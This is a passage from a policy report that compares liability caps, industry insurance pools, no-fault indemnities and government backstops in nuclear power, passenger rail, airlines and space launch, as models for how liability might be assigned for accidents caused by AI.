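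### The Duke Power decision

Environmental groups and people living near planned reactors argued that the cap unconstitutionally deprived accident victims of compensation. A federal trial court in North Carolina agreed in 1977. It found that the law did not ensure adequate compensation, encouraged carelessness, and treated victims of nuclear accidents worse than victims of other accidents. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*.

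The Court reasoned that without the law, victims would have had a claim against a utility or a parts maker whose money might run out early. The law gave them an assured fund of $560 million and the commitment from Congress in exchange for the right to sue for more. The Court considered this "a fair and reasonable substitute". It also held that Congress could treat nuclear victims differently to encourage private investment in nuclear power.

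Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much the companies could otherwise pay. If the owner and its suppliers could pay $10 billion between them after the $30 billion accident, ordinary law would give victims at most that much, possibly after years of argument about negligence, while Price-Anderson would give them $16.3 billion. If the companies could pay $25 billion, victims who could win in court would be worse off under the cap unless Congress made up the difference.

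The Court rejected the trial court's finding about carelessness because the cap left the safety review for reactor licences unchanged, and because the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident supported the second reason less than a year later. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the clean-up cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims and lawsuits. The second reason is weaker for AI, because a developer's model and data centres could survive an accident that did enormous damage elsewhere.

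### The record since 1957

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they hadn't spent. They also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The insurers' pool later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

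Insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went on claims and $29 million on expenses. This was within the private cover at the time, which was $140 million according to the NRC and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

Between 1957 and the end of 2018, the pool received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, including expenses and some policies outside Price-Anderson. No accident has exhausted the first layer, so no owner has had to pay a retrospective premium for one. The system has handled small losses well and paid quickly after an evacuation. But this record provides almost no evidence about whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion, or whether Congress would keep its promise.

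### How large is the subsidy?

Opponents call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it has given the public a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, because victims would bear the losses above the cap, and taxpayers would pay only if Congress decided to help.

Economists value the subsidy by estimating the cost of the insurance that owners would otherwise need. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes put it at about $2.3 million per reactor per year, or $237 million for the industry. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 per reactor, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

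Such estimates multiply the chance of a very large accident by the loss above the cap, and nobody knows either number well. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5 percent chance of an accident that damages a reactor core within ten years. That figure presumably covers all 94 operating reactors, which would make the yearly chance for one reactor about 1 in 19,000. The next table shows the value of the missing insurance under four assumptions.

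| Loss to the public | If every core-damage accident is this bad | If one in ten is this bad |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $730,000 per reactor per year | $73,000 |
| $200 billion | $9.8 million per reactor per year | $980,000 |

The published estimates fall inside this range, which is too wide to settle the argument. Three Mile Island was a core-damage accident but cost the public very little, so the right-hand column is probably more accurate.

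These figures all overstate what owners gain from the cap as insurance. Without the cap, an owner would go bankrupt well before paying $200 billion, so most of the loss would go unpaid anyway. But the industry says it could not build new American reactors without the cap. If so, the cap is worth more to the industry than the premiums owners avoid.

### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japanese law makes a reactor's operator strictly liable, without a cap, and protects suppliers through legal channelling. But it required Tokyo Electric Power Company, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, to have only 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time) of insurance or other security for the site.

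After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant released radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure of more than $200 billion, which probably includes cleaning up the plant, since they compare it with the cost of the clean-up at Three Mile Island.

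The company could not pay even the lower figure. To keep it from failing, the government set up a public fund in 2011 that gave it money for compensation, and in 2012 the state took majority control of the company. The company and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the fund through yearly contributions. This arrangement resembles America's retrospective premiums, except that Japan designed it after the accident and the government paid first.

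Japan's approach would probably have been better for victims than the American one. If a single American accident did $90 billion of damage, the layers would cover only 18 percent of the loss. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for an accident like Fukushima, but this counts the three reactors as separate incidents, each with its own set of premiums. Even with that limit, Congress would have to find more than $40 billion.

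It is harder to argue that unlimited liability made the Japanese operator more careful, because the operator could not have paid the full damages from an accident as large as Fukushima. The government's willingness to lend protected victims. A legislature could commit to such lending in advance, with or without a cap on liability.

### The international conventions and India

Treaties have spread a similar bargain to much of the world. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to any country, make the operator strictly and exclusively liable, require it to carry insurance, and generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The rule on courts settles in advance the kind of jurisdiction dispute that Tran expects after an AI accident across several countries. The treaties let countries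 limit liability but do not require it.

The United States belongs to a newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which came into force in 2015. Members agree to contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident in one of them exceeds a set amount. The NRC estimates that the fund would provide about $57 million extra after an American accident, which would cover 0.2 percent of a $30 billion loss. The convention appeals to American suppliers mainly because it makes their liability abroad more predictable.

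India left suppliers without that protection. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees but let the operator recover that money from a supplier whose defective equipment caused the accident. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this a key reason why foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the market. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, an attempt in 2015 to solve the problem with an insurance pool failed, largely because suppliers worried about its cost and the liability that remained.

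In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which also opened the industry to private companies (World Nuclear News, *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*). Operators can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody caused the accident deliberately. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists five liability caps set by reactor size, from 1 billion rupees ($11 million) for the smallest to 30 billion rupees ($340 million) for the largest.

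Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), an Indian law firm, explains that the government pays the difference between the operator's cap and an overall limit of 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's reserve unit. The overall limit is roughly $400 million, about 2.5 percent of the American cap. Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act* notes that the government may set a different limit.

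The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* objects that suppliers of defective equipment escape responsibility. It adds that the new law bars civil courts from hearing cases that fall under the government's claims bodies, whereas the 2010 law left room for ordinary lawsuits against operators.

India is the best evidence here that liability can keep companies out of a market, but that evidence comes mainly from suppliers, who had an obvious interest in saying so. The price of foreign reactors would have been an obstacle under any liability law. A better test will be whether foreign companies now build plants in India.

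### Why the scheme fits reactors

Price-Anderson depends on reactors being few, large and impossible to hide. In 2020 the United States had 94 operating reactors at 56 sites. Owners can't run one without a licence, so the NRC can make insurance a condition of operating and can seize a plant's revenue if its owner doesn't pay. A software company can move its work abroad much more easily than a reactor owner can.

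Pooling also requires enough reactors to share the cost. If the fleet shrank to 50, the cap would fall from $16.3 billion to $8.8 billion, even though a single accident could do just as much damage. Five AI developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer. Members must also still have an income after the accident, which is not certain even for nuclear power. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima, and American owners would owe their premiums just when a similar shutdown could cut their income.

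Finally, investigators can usually tell which reactor an accident came from. They can measure radiation on nearby land, and the NRC can define a trigger in rems and microcuries. AI harm has no equivalent unit, and harm from a model may pass through several companies' software before it reaches a victim. A legislature could still pool money for AI accidents, but it would first have to define an accident and decide whose model had caused it.

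## Passenger rail: a cap on awards and no-fault indemnities

American passenger trains often run on track their operator doesn't own, whereas a reactor owner runs its own site. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, uses freight railroads' track for more than 95 percent of its network, according to *Commuter Rail* (2009), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many local commuter agencies also rent track from freight railroads or Amtrak. A collision can therefore lead to claims against two railroads, each with good reason to blame the other.

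American law caps the total that all passengers in one rail accident can recover, currently at $401.9 million. Railroads also sign private contracts that settle in advance which of them pays, usually regardless of which one caused the accident. Congress created the cap and expressly allowed these contracts in the same 1997 law, because freight railroads worried about liability and were reluctant to share their track.

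### What the cap covers

The cap stayed at $200 million for its first 18 years. In 2015 Congress ordered that it be adjusted for inflation immediately and every five years after that.

| In force from | Cap on all passengers' awards from one accident |
|---|---|
| December 1997 | $200 million |
| February 2016 | $294.3 million |
| March 2021 | $322.9 million |
| September 2026 | $401.9 million |

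Kaplan Kirsch's *DOT Establishes Inflation-Adjusted Liability Cap on Passenger Rail Personal Injury* (2016) gives the date of the first adjustment. In the latest adjustment, the U.S. Department of Transportation raised the cap by 24 percent. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports that the notice appeared on 5 August 2026, which gave railroads until 4 September.

The cap applies to the whole accident, however many people were on the train. It includes punitive damages, which passengers can win only with clear and convincing evidence of the defendant's "conscious, flagrant indifference" to other people's rights or safety.

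Summaries of the law disagree about which companies it protects. *Rail Passenger Liability Insurance and Indemnification Reform* (2026), a draft for the Surface Transportation Board's Passenger Rail Advisory Committee, states that freight operators are outside the cap. (The Board is the federal agency that regulates the business side of railroads.) This looks like a mistake, because the U.S. Code's *Limitations on rail passenger transportation liability* caps awards "against all defendants" and defines a claim as one against Amtrak, a commuter or high-speed operator, a state, or "any rail carrier", which includes a freight railroad. GAO found commuter agencies that were unsure whether the cap protected them, but the definition covers them too. It does not mention manufacturers, so a passenger who sued the maker of a faulty brake could probably recover more than the cap allows.

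The cap doesn't limit claims by third parties. If a derailed train destroyed $100 million of homes beside the track, the owners could claim the full amount on top of whatever the passengers received. They might have trouble collecting it, because a railroad's insurance usually covers passengers and bystanders under one limit, and the passengers' claims could use it up. Railroad employees are also outside the cap because they have their own compensation law.

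Passengers received much less in exchange for this limit than people living near reactors did, and their main benefit is continued train service. Even after the worst accident, a rail passenger must prove liability under ordinary state law. There is no industry pool like Price-Anderson's, and Congress has promised nothing above the cap. The statute requires only Amtrak to hold liability coverage, and the required amount is still $200 million because the inflation adjustment applies only to the cap.

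### One collision under a no-fault contract

In a typical contract, the passenger operator pays for harm to its own passengers, staff and trains, and the host (the railroad that owns the track) pays for harm to its own staff, trains and track. Each promises to cover those losses even if the other caused them. Lawyers call this a reciprocal indemnity, or knock-for-knock. It differs from the cross-waiver common in space launch, in which each party promises not to sue the others for its own losses. AI developers could sign similar reciprocal indemnities with their customers.

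Suppose a commuter train hits a freight train on the freight railroad's track and causes $240 million of harm:

- $150 million to the commuter train's passengers
- $30 million to the commuter agency's crew and train
- $40 million to the freight railroad's crew, train, cargo and track
- $20 million to people living nearby, which the two railroads have agreed to split equally

The commuter agency's share is $190 million and the host's is $50 million. The next table compares this split with a contract under which the railroad at fault pays for everything. The last column shows a no-fault contract with an exception for gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence.

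| Cause of the collision | Fault-based contract | No-fault contract | No-fault, except for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's negligence | Agency $240 million | Agency $190 million, host $50 million | Agency $190 million, host $50 million |
| Host's negligence | Host $240 million | Agency $190 million, host $50 million | Agency $190 million, host $50 million |
| Host's gross negligence | Host $240 million | Agency $190 million, host $50 million | Host $240 million |

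The contract does not stop an injured passenger from suing the host. If the passenger wins, the agency has to reimburse the host. But if the agency can't pay, the host still owes the passenger the money, so hosts insist that agencies buy insurance.

GAO reviewed 33 contracts between commuter agencies and large freight railroads and found that 21 were no-fault, 10 mixed no-fault and fault-based terms, and 2 were fault-based. The freight railroads argued that the risk to passengers would not exist without the passenger trains, so the passenger operator should bear it. They also cited the cost of investigating accidents and their use of similar terms on one another's track. Commuter agencies have little power to negotiate because, unlike Amtrak, they have no legal right to use freight track and must accept the host's terms or go without.

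Like channelling in nuclear power, no-fault contracts save money on insurance, because only the agency needs cover for the passenger loss.

The drawback is moral hazard. Suppose a new signal would cost the host $1 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of this collision by one percentage point. The signal prevents $2.4 million of expected harm a year, but it saves the host only $500,000, so the host has no financial reason to install it. The agency would save the other $1.9 million, so it would come out ahead even if it paid for the signal itself, but it would have to know about the problem and the host would have to agree to the work. Otherwise, passengers have to rely on federal safety rules, which apply to both railroads.

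### Chase, Maryland, and gross negligence

In January 1987 three Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak train. Sixteen people died, and two members of the Conrail crew tested positive for marijuana. Amtrak had agreed to cover claims by its own passengers even if Conrail caused the accident, but it refused to pay for misconduct this serious.

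A federal trial court sided with Amtrak in 1988, holding that enforcing an indemnity for gross negligence would be against public policy because it could make railroads less safe. An appeals court threw out the decision in 1990 without settling that question, because the contract required arbitration of such disputes. The case left no binding rule, but it worried freight railroads, which had assumed that their indemnities covered everything.

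Congress responded in 1997 with one sentence that allowed passenger railroads to sign contracts that "allocate financial responsibility for claims" but did not mention gross negligence. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered a construction company's promise to indemnify Amtrak in *O&G Industries v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* It decided that the 1997 sentence overrides state laws against such indemnities, even when the protected railroad was reckless. Around the same time, a Massachusetts court took the opposite view of a 1985 contract and refused to let a freight railroad collect for its own gross negligence.

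The Surface Transportation Board has also refused to impose such indemnities. If Amtrak and a freight railroad can't agree on terms, the Board can set them, but it will not make either side pay for the other's gross negligence or wilful misconduct because it considers that contrary to its duty to promote safe railroads. This policy affects only the terms that the Board imposes, so two railroads can still agree to a broader indemnity and hope that a court will enforce it.

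Of the 31 contracts in GAO's sample with no-fault terms, 9 excluded gross negligence or similar conduct, 10 explicitly covered it, and 12 didn't mention it. One contract applies even if a train's driver has been using alcohol or drugs. Another excludes such conduct only for the first $5 million of liability, so the host bears some of the cost of its own recklessness but not the catastrophic part.

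An exclusion gives the host a stronger reason to avoid the worst mistakes, but it also brings back the argument about fault that the contract was supposed to prevent. In the $240 million collision, $190 million depends on whether the host was grossly negligent, so both sides would probably go to court over it.

### When a state cannot promise to pay

Many commuter agencies belong to states, which generally can't be sued unless they agree to it, a protection called sovereign immunity. Some states' laws also prohibit a public agency from indemnifying a private company, so a freight railroad may be unable to get the indemnity it wants even from an agency willing to give it.

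A federal trial court held in January 2009 that the 1997 law overrides Pennsylvania's immunity statute. Immunity would no longer be a problem if other courts had generally followed that decision, but the draft for the Passenger Rail Advisory Committee still describes it as a serious obstacle in 2026, with different rules in every state. According to the draft, private operators, which have no immunity, have so far been unwilling and unable to buy as much insurance as hosts require.

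### Two accidents worth more than $200 million

On 12 September 2008 a train run by Metrolink, the Los Angeles area's commuter railroad, passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. The Metrolink driver had been sending text messages. Twenty-five people died and more than 100 were injured.

Metrolink and the contractor that employed the driver paid $200 million, the full amount of the cap at the time. A Los Angeles judge then had to divide it among victims whose damages he put as high as $350 million. At that figure, the cap cost the victims $150 million, or 43 percent of what they were owed. If Congress had adjusted the cap for inflation from the beginning, it would have been about $270 million in 2008, still $80 million less than the judge's highest estimate.

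The accident made railroads safer, mostly through regulation. A month later Congress required most passenger lines to install positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train if the driver misses a signal.

In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the speed limit. Eight people died and about 200 were injured. The cap was still $200 million, but in December Congress set a special limit of $295 million for that accident. Amtrak settled the claims for $265 million, which was $65 million more than the victims could have received under the old cap.

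Congress did not raise the limit for the victims at Chatsworth. Raising it after the Philadelphia accident was easier because Amtrak already depends on federal money. A private company that had relied on the law and bought $200 million of insurance would have had a much better reason to object.

### How the cap became an insurance requirement

Commuter agencies' contracts usually require them to insure up to the cap, whatever its level. APTA (2021), a report for the American public transport trade association, found this requirement in contracts with track owners, maintenance companies and suppliers of positive train control. When the government raises the cap for inflation, agencies therefore have to buy more insurance.

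The press often blames federal law for this, but the statute does not make the cap a minimum for commuter agencies. Streetsblog USA's *This Doomsday Law Could Stop Trains Across America* (2026) says Congress imposed that minimum on every railroad, and Smart Cities Dive makes a similar claim. Even so, an agency that ignored its contracts could lose access to the track, as the insurance broker Aon explains in *Commuter Rail Liability Cap Increase* (2026), so the practical result is much the same.

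No single insurer will sell a policy this large. An agency instead builds a "tower" in which it pays the first few million dollars itself and different insurers cover successive layers above that. Caltrain, which runs trains between San Francisco and San Jose, had a tower of $323 million in August 2026. According to Caltrain's *Approve and Ratify Fiscal Year 2027 Insurance Program* (2026), a contractor carried the layer between $200 million and $300 million. At one earlier renewal, several of Metrolink's insurers would cover no more than $10 million each. If every insurer had that limit, a $402 million tower would need about 40 insurers.

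Insurers began to leave this market or reduce their cover in about 2019. APTA reported premium increases of up to 80 percent and argued that the agencies' own risks did not explain them, because commuter rail has few large claims and positive train control had made accidents less likely. Insurers seem to disagree. Metrolink's general counsel reported in *Annual Renewal of Insurance Program for 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (Del Rio, 2026) that the cost of passenger rail claims had risen considerably over the past decade, along with jury awards and legal expenses. Aon adds that the same underwriters insure freight railroads and were worried by the 2023 freight derailment at East Palestine, Ohio. Both explanations could be true, since fewer accidents can still cost more if each leads to a much larger award.

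A new cap takes effect 30 days after the notice, but assembling an insurance tower takes four to six months. All 32 commuter agencies also seek coverage at the same time from the same insurers, mostly in London, elsewhere in Europe, and Bermuda.

### Were the warnings right?

Before the 2026 increase, Streetsblog USA reported that experts thought insurers almost certainly couldn't supply the extra cover, and it warned that trains might stop. But by June, two months before the official notice, Metrolink had found insurers for a $402 million tower. Its cover rose by about $55 million, and Del Rio put the extra premium at about $600,000. Smart Cities Dive gives similar figures for two other Californian operators, $790,000 for Caltrain and $630,000 for the North County Transit District near San Diego.

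Metrolink's price was still high for cover that should almost never pay out. Ignoring expenses, the insurers would break even if an accident used up the whole $55 million about once in 90 years. For the private insurance on an American reactor site, the equivalent is about once in 450 years. Either insurers expect enormous rail accidents fairly often, or they can charge extra because few of them will sell this cover. The second explanation seems more likely for the top layers of an insurance tower, and APTA also thinks scarcity keeps those layers expensive.

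Metrolink is a large agency that started early, so its success is weak evidence about small or new operators. According to Streetsblog USA, some small railroads already spend a tenth or more of their budgets on insurance. One planned commuter service told GAO in 2009 that it expected to spend 20 percent. The contracts are therefore more likely to prevent new services from starting than to shut down Metrolink in Los Angeles.

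### Proposals for changing the cap

A March 2026 draft by the Passenger Rail Advisory Committee's liability subcommittee recommends returning the cap to $200 million or ending the automatic adjustments. Experts would then base later increases on accident claims and how much insurance is available, and agencies would have at least a year to comply. The subcommittee also wants the government to consider a national insurance pool, uniform rules on indemnities, and a federal backstop for losses above the cap until the industry builds a reserve. The full committee had taken no formal action on these ideas when the draft appeared.

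A $200 million cap would make insurance cheaper mainly by reducing payments to injured passengers. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the limit would be worth about half of what Congress originally set. After an accident with $350 million of passenger losses, $150 million would go uncompensated, as it did at Chatsworth, whereas the current cap would allow full compensation. The backstop could make up the difference, but it would need unusual terms requiring the government to pay victims directly. Railroads owe passengers nothing above the cap, so a government promise to pay railroads' debts would not cover the shortfall.

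Congress has considered milder changes. U.S. Congress' *Passenger Rail Liability Adjustment Act of 2025* (2025) would have given railroads 90 days to comply with the 2026 adjustment, but it never left committee. A larger transport bill, H.R. 8870, would allow a year. According to APTA's *H.R. 8870, the BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), a group of railroads, insurers, employees and victims' advocates would also recommend each adjustment, which would have to be between 2 and 10 percent. If the group or the government failed to act, the cap would automatically rise by 10 percent.

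Under that rule the 2026 cap could have been at most $355 million. An increase of 10 percent every five years is 1.9 percent a year, so passengers' protection would shrink in real terms whenever inflation was higher. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reports that the bill cleared its House committee in May 2026 but never reached a full House vote.

Another option is to leave the cap alone and change the contracts. Caltrain has considered asking its partners to accept $323 million of insurance, and has also considered covering the top layer itself. Passengers would keep their right to recover up to $401.9 million. The host would bear more risk, because it might have to pay the last $79 million if it were liable and the agency ran out of money. Freight railroads are unlikely to agree to this without being paid, but it would give them a stronger reason to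 prevent accidents.

### Britain's alternative

Britain requires its licensed railway companies to join a Claims Allocation and Handling Agreement. One company takes the lead in dealing with victims, so they don't have to work out which company was responsible. The companies divide small claims among themselves by fixed no-fault rules and large ones according to legal responsibility. The agreement doesn't limit what victims can recover.

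This makes more sense than applying no-fault rules to every claim. Investigating who caused a £3,000 injury can easily cost more than £3,000, but after a major collision the cost of an investigation is small compared with the damages, and safety officials will investigate anyway. In the $240 million example, a negligent host would pay the full amount under the British approach, so it would have a strong incentive to install the $1 million signal. The disadvantage is that both railroads would then need insurance for the whole loss, when insurers already struggle to provide that much coverage to one.

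## Airlines and space launch: liability tiers and government indemnity

Under the law on international flights, an airline owes roughly the first $200,000 of each passenger's claim whether or not it was at fault. It owes the rest, without limit, unless it proves that it wasn't negligent. Britain's rail companies draw a similar line between claims, considering fault only when they divide large ones. American rocket companies insure each launch up to an amount that the government calculates, and the government may pay for losses above that if Congress approves the money.

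### How airlines lost their cap

The 1929 Warsaw Convention capped what an airline owed for each passenger killed or injured on an international flight at 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300 in the 1950s. In exchange, passengers no longer had to prove negligence. The airline had to pay up to the cap unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. Passengers could recover more only by proving wilful misconduct, which roughly means that the airline's staff knew they were doing wrong or didn't care.

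Governments agreed to double the cap in 1955, but the United States thought the new cap was still too low, and in 1965 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It withdrew the notice in May 1966, after airlines agreed among themselves to pay up to $75,000 per passenger on flights to, from or through the United States. They also gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures.

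Passengers' lawyers then concentrated on proving wilful misconduct, which removed the cap. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. An American jury later found the crew guilty of wilful misconduct. Another jury reached the same finding against Pan Am over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. The low cap therefore caused the long lawsuits it was supposed to prevent, because a family with a $2 million loss could raise its award from $75,000 to the full amount by proving wilful misconduct.

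In 1995 many of the world's airlines agreed to give up the Warsaw Convention's liability cap. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which came into force in 2003, put similar terms into a treaty. Airlines could accept this because by then they could buy enough insurance to cover a major crash. The Warsaw cap is a rare example of one that protected a young industry and later ended, whereas American reactor owners have kept theirs for almost 70 years. But by the 1990s insurers had far more experience with plane crashes than they have even now with reactor accidents.

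### One claim below the threshold and one above

The Montreal Convention's threshold for strict liability rises with inflation. According to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the threshold began at 100,000 special drawing rights, rose to 128,821 in December 2019, and has been 151,880 since 28 December 2024. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* converts the current figure to about $202,500.

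Suppose sudden turbulence breaks a passenger's leg and causes $120,000 of losses, or about 90,000 special drawing rights. The airline owes the full amount even if nobody could have predicted the turbulence. It can reduce the payment only by showing that the passenger was partly to blame, for example by ignoring the seat belt sign.

Suppose a passenger dies and the family proves losses of $2 million. The airline owes the first $202,500 regardless of fault. It also owes the other $1,797,500 unless it proves it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was entirely to blame. Deneys' *Soaring limits airline liability under Montreal Convention 1999*, a note by a South African law firm, explains that these defences apply only to the part of a claim above that first tier.

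The table compares these claims under the old and new rules, assuming no wilful misconduct. "Careful" means the airline can prove it took the necessary care.

| Rule | $120,000 claim, negligent airline | $120,000 claim, careful airline | $2 million claim, negligent airline | $2 million claim, careful airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention of 1929 | $8,300 | Nothing | $8,300 | Nothing |
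| Airlines' agreement of 1966 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Montreal Convention today | $120,000 | $120,000 | $2 million | $202,500 |

Airlines tell passengers in ticket notices that "there are no financial limits" for death or injury, using wording supplied by IATA, the airlines' trade association. This is accurate, but the threshold works as a cap for an airline that proves it was not negligent.

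### A cap only for the careful

If a crash kills 200 passengers with losses of $2 million each, a careful airline owes $40.5 million and a negligent one owes $400 million. Taking care, and keeping records that prove it, therefore saves the airline $359.5 million in such a crash. An ordinary cap can weaken the incentive to take care, as in the earlier example of a $100 billion AI accident, because a careless developer keeps the protection it would lose under Montreal's rule.

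The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows what went wrong. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, and investigators never established why. An airline in that position can hardly prove that it wasn't negligent, but families suing under ordinary negligence law would find it just as hard to prove that it was. A neural network's failure could be equally difficult to explain. A presumption of reasonable care would require victims to prove negligence despite that uncertainty, instead of requiring the company to disprove it, as Montreal's rule would.

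However, Montreal's rule does little to make insurance easier to find, because the insurer still has to plan for the full amount, here $400 million, as it would under a presumption of reasonable care. Airlines can buy that much cover. If AI developers can't, a cap that protects only careful companies would not solve the insurance problem that leads people to propose a cap.

### Seven days' notice in September 2001

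The Montreal Convention protects passengers but not people on the ground, who depend on national law. On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them in the World Trade Center.

Standard aviation policies excluded war and terrorism, but insurers had sold that cover back to airlines cheaply, with a right to cancel at seven days' notice. They gave notice on 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks in the United States, and a week later airlines lost their war-risk cover for harm to third parties. Insurers then offered replacement cover of at most $50 million a year for each airline, although many airlines had previously had $1 billion or more. Lenders and aircraft lessors required much more than $50 million, so even airlines far from the attacks would have had to stop flying. Britain and other European governments took on the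 uninsured risk within days.

Congress passed a rescue law that President Bush signed on 22 September. It had four main parts:

- up to $5 billion in grants and $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines
- a cap on each airline's liability for the 11 September crashes, equal to its liability insurance (about $1.5 billion per aircraft)
- a federal fund for people injured in the attacks and the families of those who died, with no limit on its total payments
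- a limit on airlines' liability to third parties for future acts of terrorism, with the government responsible for the rest

By 2004, when it finished its original work, the compensation fund had paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people. The average award for a death was a little over $2 million. Almost all eligible families accepted and gave up their right to sue the airlines, while fewer than 100 went to court instead. Most of these victims therefore lost little money because of the cap, since taxpayers compensated them.

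The fund did not pay for property damage or lost business. Owners and their insurers could still sue the airlines, but the two aircraft that hit the World Trade Center together had only about $3 billion of liability insurance, and the attacks cost the insurance industry more than $30 billion. The cap left the insurers of the buildings and businesses to bear most of that cost.

Congress capped the airlines' liability eleven days after the September 11 attacks, so the cap could not have made them less careful before the attacks. It could make other companies less careful if they now expect similar help. A legislature that caps liability after a disaster also loses bargaining power. Reactor owners had to accept insurance requirements and inspections to get their cap, but by late September 2001 the airlines needed money immediately, and Congress could not demand much in return.

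### An emergency measure that lasted 13 years

For future attacks, the law let the Secretary of Transportation certify that an airline was a victim of terrorism. The airline would then owe third parties at most $100 million for the attack, and the government would be responsible for the rest. Congress first allowed this for 180 days but extended it repeatedly, and according to the U.S. Code, it ultimately covered attacks from 22 September 2001 to 11 December 2014.

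The government also sold airlines the war-risk insurance that private companies had withdrawn. Congress later ordered it to add cover for aircraft, passengers and crew. The U.S. Code (2011) limited an airline's total premium for the wider policy to twice what it had been paying for third-party cover alone. That limit would have made it hard for private insurers to return to the market. This may be one reason the programme lasted so long, although airlines also had a strong incentive to ask for extensions.

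Insurers underpriced terrorism before the September 11 attacks because they had never seen aircraft do nearly as much damage on the ground. The attacks changed their view of the risk in a day, and they cancelled cover for every airline. If a law required AI developers to carry insurance, one catastrophe could leave all of them without it in the same week, including those whose models had nothing to do with the accident. Legislators would have to decide beforehand whether those developers must shut down, may operate uninsured, or can get cover from the government.

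### Calculating the maximum probable loss

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rockets, and since 1988 federal law has divided the cost of accidents between launch companies and the government. Treaty obligations were part of the reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Under agreements from 1967 and 1972, the United States is liable to other countries for damage caused by rockets launched from its territory, including private ones.

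Before a launch, the FAA calculates the maximum probable loss, the largest loss it could reasonably expect the launch to cause. It simulates many possible failures and estimates where debris would fall and how many people it would hit, counting each third-party casualty as $3 million. It then sets the maximum probable loss at the amount that losses have a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding, or a 1 in 100,000 chance for damage to government property.

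Suppose the simulations give these results for one launch. The probabilities are invented.

| Third-party casualties | Loss | Chance of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| 4 | $12 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 | $90 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 300 | $900 million | 1 in 300 million |

The maximum probable loss is $90 million, so the company must insure that amount. Worse accidents are possible, but the FAA treats them as too unlikely to require private cover. Actual figures are often around $100 million, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an advisory group drawn mainly from the space industry and its insurers.

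The FAA chose the 1-in-10-million threshold to keep an insurance requirement in place, not on scientific grounds. In 1996 it estimated that a launch from a federal site had about a 1-in-1-million chance of injuring a member of the public. Using that number as the threshold would have made the maximum probable loss zero, and nobody would have needed insurance. The FAA didn't think Congress had intended this, so it picked a stricter threshold.

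The FAA committee wants a threshold of 1 in 1 million, which in the example would reduce the required insurance from $90 million to $12 million, where the government's share would then begin. The committee argues that safety rules already use the same figure for the risk to an individual, and that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no bystanders.

This clean record, like others for rare disasters, is weak evidence. If the true chance of injuring a bystander were 1 in 10,000 per launch, 1,000 launches would still have a 90 percent chance of injuring no bystanders. Both thresholds therefore depend almost entirely on the FAA's simulations.

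The value of $3 million per casualty is also questionable, because the FAA has used it since the 1980s without adjusting it for inflation. The committee wants to keep it, but notes that the federal disaster agency valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020. At that value, the maximum probable loss in the example would be $225 million. The committee considers requirements of $300 million to $400 million unrealistic across the industry.

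Launch companies have a stronger complaint about the secrecy of the FAA's risk calculations. The agency refused to give the committee full access to its contractor's reports on them. An insurance requirement encourages precautions much more effectively when companies know how the regulator calculated it. If launch companies could see which towns or flight paths raised their requirement most, they could choose safer routes and pay less for insurance.

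### Insurance and cross-waivers

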